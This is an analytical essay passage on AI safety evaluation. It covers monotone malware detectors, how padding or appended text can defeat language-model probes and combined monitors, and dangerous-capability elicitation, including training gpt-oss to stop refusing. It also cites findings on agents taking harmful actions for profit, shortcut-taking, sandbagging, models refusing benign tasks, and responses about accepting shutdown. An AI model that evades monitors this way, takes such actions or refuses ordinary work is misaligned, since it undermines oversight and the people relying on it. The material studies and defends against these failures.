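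Herzog and colleagues tested this on 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. They used five kinds of attack, which added as many as 100 harmless code fragments to each malicious app that the detector had caught. The strongest attack, in which the attacker knew the whole model, succeeded against 96.5% of these apps when the final weights were unrestricted and against none when they could not be negative.

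When nobody was attacking, the restriction lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 48.1 to 38.4. Two of the twelve existing detectors compared, neither monotone, scored higher than 38.4. In another experiment, the attacker modified all the malware, and the modified apps also entered the monthly updates. The unrestricted version then fell to 36.7, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. Which version is better therefore depends on how often attackers pad their apps.

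Earlier monotone detectors also lost accuracy. In 2018, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on Windows programs and reported a drop of about 13% in the detection rate, which they saw as a trade-off for security. In the 2026 comparison, restricting a standard neural network to non-negative weights reduced its F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1.

### Harmless evidence no longer counts

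Accuracy falls because a monotone monitor can't treat anything as evidence that an input is harmless. For example, a torch app that can switch on the camera flash and send text messages is suspicious because a torch shouldn't need to send texts. A messaging app may have both abilities, along with a contact list and a message editor that explain why it sends texts. If a monotone detector flags the torch app, it must also flag the messaging app, because the messaging app has every feature the torch app has.

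More detailed features reduce the problem, because they make a harmless app less likely to contain every feature of a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this conflict affects 32% of malware when detectors read only the 10,000 strings that older detectors use, but 3% when they read every string. MalSets can read strings that first appeared after its training, because it uses a general text encoder instead of a fixed list.

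A detector that counts harmless evidence against an alarm can still keep its alarm on particular files, but this is harder to prove. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted a malicious PDF to stay flagged however many pages from harmless documents an attacker inserted. In their data, inserting pages could switch on up to 1,195 yes-or-no features, which allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. For a monotone detector, the original file would be the worst case, so one evaluation would be enough. For their network, they instead used a form of interval propagation to bound the output for all the combinations together.

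Chen and colleagues also considered other limited insertions and deletions. They could prove that an average of 92.27% of the malicious test files would stay flagged across three such properties. The network was 99.74% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary detectors. They note that two earlier attempts to make malware detectors robust by retraining them on examples of attacks had raised false alarm rates to 85% and 67%.

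### Averages and maxima over a text

Monitors for language models also have to combine many pieces of evidence. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a language model's activations, the model's internal numbers for each token. The model produces these anyway, so running a probe takes much less compute than having a second language model read the same text.

Suppose three tokens score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and a monitor raises an alarm when their combined score is above 0.3. Their average is 0.4 and their maximum is 0.9, so the monitor raises an alarm whichever one it uses. If somebody adds seven tokens that each score 0.1, the average falls to 0.19 and no longer triggers the alarm, but the maximum is still 0.9 and does.

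This assumes that the new tokens don't change the scores of the old ones, which depends on where they go. Most language models that generate text use causal attention, in which the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. From this we can derive a guarantee for appended text:

1. Appending tokens leaves the activations of all earlier tokens unchanged.
2. The probe therefore gives those tokens the same scores as before.
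3. The maximum over the longer text includes all the old scores, so it is at least as high as the old maximum.

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any token scores above the threshold, appending text cannot remove the alarm. The same argument applies to probes that also use earlier tokens, as long as they never use later ones.

The derivation applies to whole tokens, but adding letters to the last word may change how the model divides that word into tokens. The derivation also requires the monitor to keep every score. A monitor that discards older tokens' scores when a conversation becomes too long may lose the score that raised the alarm.

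Text added to the end of a user's message can't remove an alarm that the original message caused. But because it comes before the model's reply, it can change the reply and so remove an alarm that depended on the reply.

Adding text before or inside a harmful passage changes the activations of the later tokens, so their scores may fall. This is often correct, since a threatening message should score lower after "I received this today, should I call the police?" than alone. A language monitor that was monotone for every kind of addition would have to ignore such context.

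### False alarms in long inputs

Several other ways of combining scores also keep the guarantee for appended text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Appending text creates new runs but doesn't change the old ones, so the highest average can't fall. Another method, MultiMax, gives each token several kinds of score and adds up the highest score of each kind. None of these maxima can fall when text is appended, so their sum can't either.

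An attention probe instead takes a weighted average over the whole text, giving more weight to tokens that seem important. It has no such guarantee because added tokens take some of the weight.

Kramár and colleagues trained these probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts with the request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged over 900,000 tokens.

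| How the probe combines scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |

The derivation covers only the prompts where the code came last, but the probes that use maxima also did well overall. An attention probe can also learn to handle long inputs. One trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of the harmful ones, but this training took 22 times the resources and gives no guarantee about other kinds of padding.

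Using a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

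Technical vocabulary can also cause false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes often flag harmless discussions of biology because a few sensitive terms score highly. They average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and train the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows, so one alarming word has less influence. At a 1% false alarm rate, their method increased the detection rate by 35.55% compared with strong earlier probes.

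A monitor could also base its alarm on the mean of the eight highest window scores. The guarantee for appended text would still hold once there were at least eight windows, because adding scores to a list can't lower the mean of its eight highest.

### When an alarm should end

In some systems, the score is supposed to fall as a conversation continues. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. A harmful request should raise the probe's score, but a refusal should lower it again so that the refusal can reach the user. The researchers therefore divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately.

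A chunk counted as flagged if any token in it scored above the threshold. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

Whether an alarm survives appended text then depends on how the operator uses the scores. The latest score can fall at any time, but a record that an earlier token's score exceeded the threshold is permanent. An operator who blocks the conversation after the first alarm keeps the guarantee, but also blocks any harmless conversation that causes one false alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at the AI company Anthropic, in which one flag blocks the rest of the response. They trained its probe to avoid confident false alarms at any point in a harmless exchange.

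### Language models as judges

An operator can also use a language model as a monitor by giving it the text and asking whether anything in it is harmful. Such a monitor isn't guaranteed to keep its alarm when harmless text is added, even if that text is appended at the end. The model writes its verdict after reading everything, so the added text can affect the verdict, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that it can only push the verdict towards "harmful".

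Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones and asked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones by number. When they added more harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. A monotone monitor would not lose sensitivity in this way.

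The models' counts of harmful sentences stayed close to the true number, although the models often picked the wrong sentences. They found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of a text. The texts combined unrelated social media posts and comments, so the results may differ for coherent documents.

Adding harmless content may weaken detection less in larger models. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, missed 11% of short harmful prompts and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short prompts and 6% of the long ones. The short and long prompts contained different requests, so the comparison is approximate.

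An operator can restore part of the guarantee by asking the judge about each sentence separately and raising an alarm if it flags any of them. Adding whole sentences then can't remove an alarm if the judge always gives the same answer to the same sentence. But each added sentence is another chance for a false alarm. One of the models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested, Llama 3, caught 98% of toxic comments when it read them one at a time, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 30% of harmless ones. If these errors were independent, a discussion of ten harmless comments would cause a false alarm 97% of the time. The judge would also miss harm that is clear only when several sentences are read together.

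Alternatively, the judge can check a text repeatedly as it grows and keep any alarm it raises. Text added later can't change the result of an earlier check. This method suits a model's output, which appears one token at a time, better than a prompt that arrives all at once.

### Combining monitors

Operators often use several monitors together. Whether the combination is monotone depends on the monitors and on the rule used to combine them. The table assumes that both monitors are monotone for the additions in question.

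| Rule | Can added content remove the alarm? |
|---|---|
| Alarm if either monitor alarms | No |
| Alarm if both monitors alarm | No |
| Alarm if the average of their scores exceeds a threshold | No |
| Alarm if the first monitor alarms, unless the second recognises a legitimate purpose | Yes |

The last rule fails because added content may leave the first monitor's alarm in place but make the second monitor detect a legitimate purpose, which cancels the alarm. The second monitor is monotone, but under this rule a rise in its score makes an alarm less likely.

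If only one of the monitors is monotone, the first rule still keeps the alarm on every item that this monitor flags, whatever the other one does. The rule also raises more false alarms, since two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless items may together flag up to 2%. The second and third rules lose their guarantee, because a fall in the other monitor's score can remove the alarm.

Anthropic's system combines a probe with a language model trained as a classifier. The probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and either score can be negative. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives 1, the final score is 1.55, which raises an alarm. If adding harmless content leaves the probe's score at 2 but lowers the classifier's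 to −3, the final score falls to −0.25 and the system raises no alarm.

Giving the classifier this influence helps keep false alarms low. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged only 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. People who spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat it found one serious weakness. This suggests the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't prove that padding can never remove an alarm.

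Kramár and colleagues combine the two kinds of monitor differently. Their system clears the prompt if the probe's score is low and raises an alarm if it is high. It uses a language model only when the score is in between, and that model's verdict is final. If the probe takes a maximum, appended text cannot cancel an alarm above the upper threshold, because the language model is not used there. In the middle range, appended text can still change the verdict. Lowering the upper threshold extends the guarantee to more prompts, but the language model can then correct fewer of the probe's false alarms.

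## Does testing the most capable model under the most favourable conditions cover weaker cases?

An AI company may sell a model in several sizes, and customers can run each size with different tools, instructions and computing budgets. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities can't test every combination, so they test a few cases and infer what would happen in the rest. Three of these inferences rely on a covering order:

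| What evaluators test | What they draw a conclusion about | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | A less capable one | If the less capable model is dangerous, so is the more capable one |
| A model with its safeguards removed and every aid to performance | The same model in ordinary use | If the model can cause harm in ordinary use, it can also do so in the test |
| An easier task, which the model fails | A harder, dangerous task | If the model can do the harder task, it can do the easier one |

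The last column gives the second premise in each case, where "failure" means that the model poses the danger in question. The easier task is above the harder one in this order because a model that succeeds on the harder task should also succeed on the easier one.

### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

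The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reduces the duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know its design, abilities and safeguards well enough to make the comparison. It may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if:

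- it foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- it knows of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

The company may ignore minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. It must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

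If a model qualifies, the company no longer needs independent experts to evaluate it for that risk before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updates it would otherwise send to the EU's AI Office every six months.

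The company must still assess the risks, run its own evaluations and report serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The Code uses a similar comparison for theft. A company doesn't have to protect a model's parameters if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. The exemption doesn't specify how to compare two models when each is better than the other at some things.

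### Models that benchmarks can't rank

Suppose two benchmarks are relevant to cyberattacks, one on finding flaws in software and one on exploiting them. Model A scores 60 on finding flaws and 40 on exploiting them, while model B scores 50 and 45. Neither can serve as the reference model for the other, because each scores higher on one benchmark. Averaging the scores would put A ahead, by 50 to 47.5, but would hide B's advantage in exploiting flaws. A third model that scores 48 and 38 is below both A and B on each benchmark, so either could serve as its reference.

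Such crossings also occur among current models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how reliably 18 models solve elementary tasks. GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0% on mathematical tasks and 21.3% on visual ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.5% and 4.1%. (With only 40 groups of mathematical tasks, the first gap could be partly chance.)

Chance also complicates the rule. A model that can answer half of all questions of a given kind will typically score within about 3.5 points of 50% on a 200-question benchmark, so two equally able models often differ by 5 points. If a company ran the same model twice on ten such benchmarks, the second run would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them. Without some tolerance, the rule would therefore almost always reject an identical copy of the reference model. But the more tolerance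 a company allows, the more likely it is to accept a model that is more capable than the reference model, which is why the Code also requires a safety margin.

Tolerance also causes a problem when comparisons are chained. A covering order has to hold along the whole chain, but "at most two points higher" doesn't, so after ten comparisons the last model could be 20 points above the first. The Code limits this drift by requiring each newer reference model to have passed a full assessment of its own.

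### Less capable models that behave worse

Model names and prices don't reliably show which of a company's models is more capable. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused some harmless requests.

Even a correct ranking of models by ability may not match their ranking by propensity, which is how readily a model does something. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 is better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. So good behaviour by Mythos in a test would not show that Sonnet 5 behaves equally well.

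A more capable model can also misbehave more often than a weaker one. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that, in coding tasks, the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, a less capable predecessor. So testing only the most capable model, or only the least capable one, doesn't necessarily cover misbehaviour in the others.

If the danger is an accident rather than deliberate misuse, the less capable model may well be the worse case. For example, an agent that often misreads file names is more likely to delete the wrong folder.

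The EU rule partly allows for this. Under the third condition, a known difference in propensity can disqualify a model even if all its benchmark scores are lower. But the company can only know about such a difference if it has tested both models' behaviour, because ability benchmarks won't reveal it.

### Testing with the safeguards removed

A model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored higher than the experts after OpenAI researchers trained it to stop refusing and to answer biology questions better.

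Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools, more time to reason or further training. The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires companies to elicit at least as much capability as the attackers they are worried about could, and to test the model with the tools that customers will probably use. It also requires precautions against sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model.

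If a safety filter only blocks answers and never changes them, a test of the model without the filter provably covers its use with the filter. Any answer that gets through the filter is one the model could also have given without it. So if the unfiltered model never gives working instructions for an attack, the filtered model doesn't either.

The proof doesn't apply when the refusals come from training rather than a filter. The helpful-only model then has different parameters from the model that refuses, and the training that removed the refusals might also have damaged its abilities. Wallace and colleagues checked for this and found that refusals fell to nearly 0% while the model maintained its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

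A test without safeguards also doesn't cover the failures that safeguards cause. A filter might stop an agent after it has deleted an old backup but before it has saved the new one. A filter can also block harmless work. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts, although all the tasks were benign.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users could then remove its safeguards and train it further, so the released version would not be the most dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to build the most dangerous version themselves before the release.

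They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained it for two kinds of harm:

- For biology, it learned to use a web browser and practised on expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
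- For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes data to find a hidden string. It had a terminal with security tools, and web access with the sites containing solutions blocked.

The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged below the "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

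The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. On four outside benchmarks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests. On professional-level challenges, training improved its score by less than the margin of error. In simulated company networks, neither model could complete an attack without hints.

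The argument combines two of the inferences in the table. Even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that the team could build was at most about as capable as o3, and o3 was below the threshold. So gpt-oss in ordinary use should be below it too. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Testing the retrained model covers only attackers who do no better than the researchers did. Wallace and colleagues list several ways to do better. Their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker could train the model on such documents again. The team tried some further methods on the hacking tests, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none improved the score by more than four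 points.

Elicitation methods also improve after a test. The EU Code therefore requires a company to update its report if new tools, further training or a larger computing budget materially change what a model can do.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other developers, but they didn't retrain those models to be dangerous. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is an error on the safe side. They warn, however, that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one looks only slightly riskier than the last.

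### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do not perform best with the largest reasoning budget, so a tester cannot assume that this setting shows a model at its most capable.

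In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the distraction was snippets of computer code. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did better on the code version with a larger reasoning budget.

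In another task, models had to predict students' grades from details of their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are weaker predictors. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning either by asking the model for more or less of it, or by letting the model answer each question five times and comparing its shorter and longer attempts. On the fruit question with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish. The decline did not appear when the researchers controlled R1's reasoning budget.

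*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports results from both methods for another model, R1-32B. When the researchers didn't control the reasoning length, accuracy was 54.2% on attempts with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 47.3% on those with 12,000 to 16,000. When they forced the model to reason for those lengths, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 48.2%.

Evidence from newer models mostly shows that extra reasoning stops helping, or costs a little accuracy:

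- In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to its highest setting lowered its score on a programming benchmark by half a point.
- *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares four effort levels for Kimi K3 on four benchmarks and finds that more reasoning did not always raise its success rate.
- In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate on a visual test, although with only 85 questions a small effect would be hard to see.

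On many other tests, more reasoning helps. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's reliability rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest effort. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that gpt-oss did better on medical tasks at higher effort, even though it reasoned for longer on the questions it got wrong. Both results can hold because harder questions can cause both longer reasoning and wrong answers.

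### The best setting is not always the largest

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of tasks at low effort, 70% at medium and 60% at high. A tester who tried only high effort would report 60%, missing the best result of 70%. If the company adds a higher setting, the result at the highest setting can fall, but the best result across all settings can't. Only the best result therefore gives an upper limit on what users can achieve with the settings tested.

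In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 89 tasks to carry out on a computer. It completed 76 at the second-highest effort level and 73 at the highest, where it failed eight tasks it had completed at the lower level and completed five it had not. Across the two levels it completed 81 different tasks, eight more than a test at the highest level alone would have shown.

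These reversals don't prove that extra effort made any task harder for the model. The researchers ran each task only once at each effort level, and in a separate check with four runs, reversals were about as common as chance would produce. Two runs at the same effort level would also have completed more tasks between them than either would alone.

For misuse, the cause of the reversals may matter little, because an attacker who can see that an attempt failed can try again. Sun and colleagues tested a policy like this, which starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest if a check shows that the result is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17.4% lower. A safety test with one attempt per task at the highest setting would have underestimated what a user who retries this way could do.

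Testing at the highest effort setting can also overstate a model's ability. In one software benchmark, the project's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The highest setting was, however, the most revealing one for studying the tendency to take shortcuts.

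For other behaviours, the worst setting depends on the model. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76% with more reasoning. On most of the other safety questions, the amount of reasoning made no clear difference. Since nobody knows in advance which setting is worst, a tester needs to try several.

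### Concluding that a model can't do something

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it can't do what a harmful plan would require. Researchers published templates for such arguments in 2024. The evaluator describes how the model could contribute to a harm, then chooses proxy tasks that are easier or safer to test than the harmful act. If the model fails these tasks despite thorough efforts to draw out its abilities, the evaluator concludes that it couldn't carry out the plan. Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme has this form.

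The argument is strongest when the proxy is a step the plan requires. Suppose a model carrying out an attack has to find a flaw, exploit it and avoid detection. If it manages to exploit the flaw in 2% of attempts, it can complete the attack in at most 2% of attempts. This bound doesn't require a ranking of difficulty, because completing the attack includes completing that step.

An attacker may still succeed without the model completing the step, for example by having a human expert do it or by using a method that avoids it. The attacker may also be able to try the step repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

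Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but might be noticed making them against a live system.

They used their simulated networks as this kind of proxy. They thought poor performance there was a strong sign that a model lacks skills an autonomous attack would need, but that success would not show the model was dangerous. At the time, all the models they tested failed without hints.

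### Tasks that are easy for people but not for models

If the proxy just looks easier than the harmful task and isn't a necessary step in it, the argument depends on the proxy actually being easier for the model. Human judgement is a poor guide to which tasks are easier for a model.

Kelly and colleagues built their test from 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. People typically needed about a minute per question and answered 91% correctly. The top five models, which can also solve advanced mathematical problems, answered 96–98% correctly. However, they answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each for only 80–92% of the groups.

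People and models were also weakest in different subjects. In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers built the test, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' worst subjects. Across 19 subjects, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to be less accurate on the subjects where people were more accurate.

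The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it, so the test overstates how often models fail simple questions in general. This selection may also explain some of the difference between people and models.

In *PhysElite* (2026), researchers sorted physics problems into easy, medium and hard, and most models did worst on the medium ones. Four of the leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored more than 10 points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones. The researchers think this is because developers had trained these models on competition problems, which resemble the hard set, but not on the everyday exercises in the medium set. An evaluator who saw such a model struggle with the medium problems could easily underestimate it on the hard ones.

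A proxy task can mislead in the same way. In one group of four spatial questions used by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 failed attempts across all the models, while the other three together accounted for 11. An evaluator who used only that question might have concluded that most models lacked a skill they showed on the other three.

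Varying the question greatly reduces this problem. When models had four attempts at each of the four questions in a group, every model succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the groups. A model that fails all 16 attempts is therefore much more likely to lack the skill. This evidence comes from elementary questions, and the figure could be lower for long tasks such as breaking into a network.

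Varying the question also adds more information than repeating it, including after a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of individual attempts. If its errors were independent, all 16 attempts would be correct in about 70% of groups. The measured figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors recurred on the same few questions.

### Using a margin instead of a proof

The counterexamples show that none of the three inferences is valid for every model and task. But evaluators who use these inferences usually treat them as evidence, not proof, and a margin can allow for some exceptions. Suppose an evaluator can score the danger, and no weaker case scores more than δ points above the tested one. If the acceptable limit is L, all the weaker cases are within it when the tested case scores at most L − δ. With a limit of 50 and a δ of 5, the tested case has to score 45 or less.

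The evaluator then has to justify δ. On the computer tasks in the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 3 points lower at the highest effort level than at the level below it. A margin of 5 points would have covered that drop, but not the 10 to 15 points Claude Opus 4 lost on the fruit question. Gema and colleagues designed that task to expose such drops, and standard benchmarks showed little of them, but an attacker or an unlucky user may also find unusual tasks.

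The main practical argument for these inferences is that testing every combination of model and settings would take too long. The EU Code suggests that an evaluation team should usually have at least 20 working days. Three sizes of a model at five effort levels, with and without tools, make 30 combinations, which would take 600 working days, or more than two years, to test one after another. By then the company would probably have replaced the model. If evaluators concentrate on the most capable version, with thorough elicitation, they can examine it more closely than they could examine all 30.

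The EU rule also requires a company that uses it to look beyond benchmark scores for new ways the model could cause harm and for other differences from the reference model. This works best for closely related models, such as two trained on the same data by the same methods, because they are less likely to have different hidden abilities. Closely related models can still behave differently, as Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models do.

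The rule's third condition has a weakness because it covers only *known* differences. A company doesn't know about differences it hasn't looked for, and the rule removes the requirement for outside evaluators who might have found them. The company's own evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how thorough that testing is.

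## Is the most tempting or highest-stakes scenario the worst case for misbehaviour?

Evaluators often test for misbehaviour by giving a model a strong reason to misbehave. For example, they might have an agent keep a company's accounts, tell it that the company will shut it down unless profits rise, and see whether it falsifies the figures. If the agent stays honest, they may conclude that it would also stay honest when it had less to gain.

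This conclusion relies on a covering order that ranks scenarios by the strength of the incentive. Under this order, the second premise is that a model that misbehaves under a weak incentive also misbehaves under a stronger one. Since a model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, the premise has to be that the rate of misbehaviour never falls as the incentive grows.

"High stakes" can also mean severe consequences, which ranks the scenarios differently. A larger reward is a reason to break a rule, but greater harm to other people is a reason to keep it. An engineer who would never falsify an aircraft safety test might still exaggerate a mileage claim. So a scenario that combines a huge reward with huge harm isn't necessarily the hardest test.

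### Where higher stakes or incentives did not increase misbehaviour

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated dilemmas in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and programming. In one dilemma, guidelines recommend physiotherapy for a patient with mild arthritis, but the clinic that runs the agent earns more from surgery. The agent has three tools for an acceptable course of action and three for a harmful one. It counts as misaligned if it ends the task with the final harmful action.

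The researchers varied the possible consequences from small fines to deaths or massive losses. Misalignment rose from 70.3% at high stakes to 88.2% at low stakes, so a tester who used only the highest stakes would have underestimated misalignment at lower ones.

However, an earlier experiment in the same paper found the opposite. Misalignment fell from 79.7% at high stakes to 75.8% at medium and 68.4% at low. In that experiment, the simulated environment refused to carry out harmful actions, while in the later one it warned the agent but then allowed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strictness of the feedback changes the effect of the stakes.

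Both experiments used only Qwen3-235B, and in a setting they shared, high stakes with warnings, the rate was 70.3% in one and 90.8% in the other. That gap is larger than the effect of the stakes in either experiment, so the results don't establish whether higher stakes raise or lower the rate. They do show that a tester can't assume the highest-stakes scenario is the worst case.

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compared models with people on business dilemmas. Each dilemma has a business goal and a company rule that fits the situation badly. Some versions add pressure to break the rule. In one, an employee could earn a bonus and probably a promotion by promising a customer a feature that company policy doesn't allow. The person or model can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior.

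People broke the rule in 10.9% of cases without added pressure and 20.1% when they stood to gain personally. With the same incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in 0.6–4.0% of cases. The figures imply that GPT-5 broke it in at most about 4% of cases without the incentive, so its rate had little room to fall. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 provide clearer evidence that rule-breaking can fall when a model stands to gain, because they broke the rule in roughly 70% of cases without pressure and less often with the incentive.

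Breaking a rule that fits the situation badly isn't always misbehaviour. But adding a bribe to make this test harder would have made it easier for those two models to pass.

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models from the GPT-6 and Claude families. In the study, someone challenged an agent's audit estimate and added either a hint about career rewards or a neutral sentence. The agents gave way in 3.5% of trials with the hint (52 of 1,484) and 13.1% of trials with the neutral sentence (194 of 1,484). They often escalated the matter instead, although this depended on who hinted at the rewards.

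An incentive can also have no effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities from illness, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

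Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the work. Work done for a highly valued outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is consistent with chance, and the win rate showed no trend as the difference in value grew. Urging the models to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they were capable of better work.

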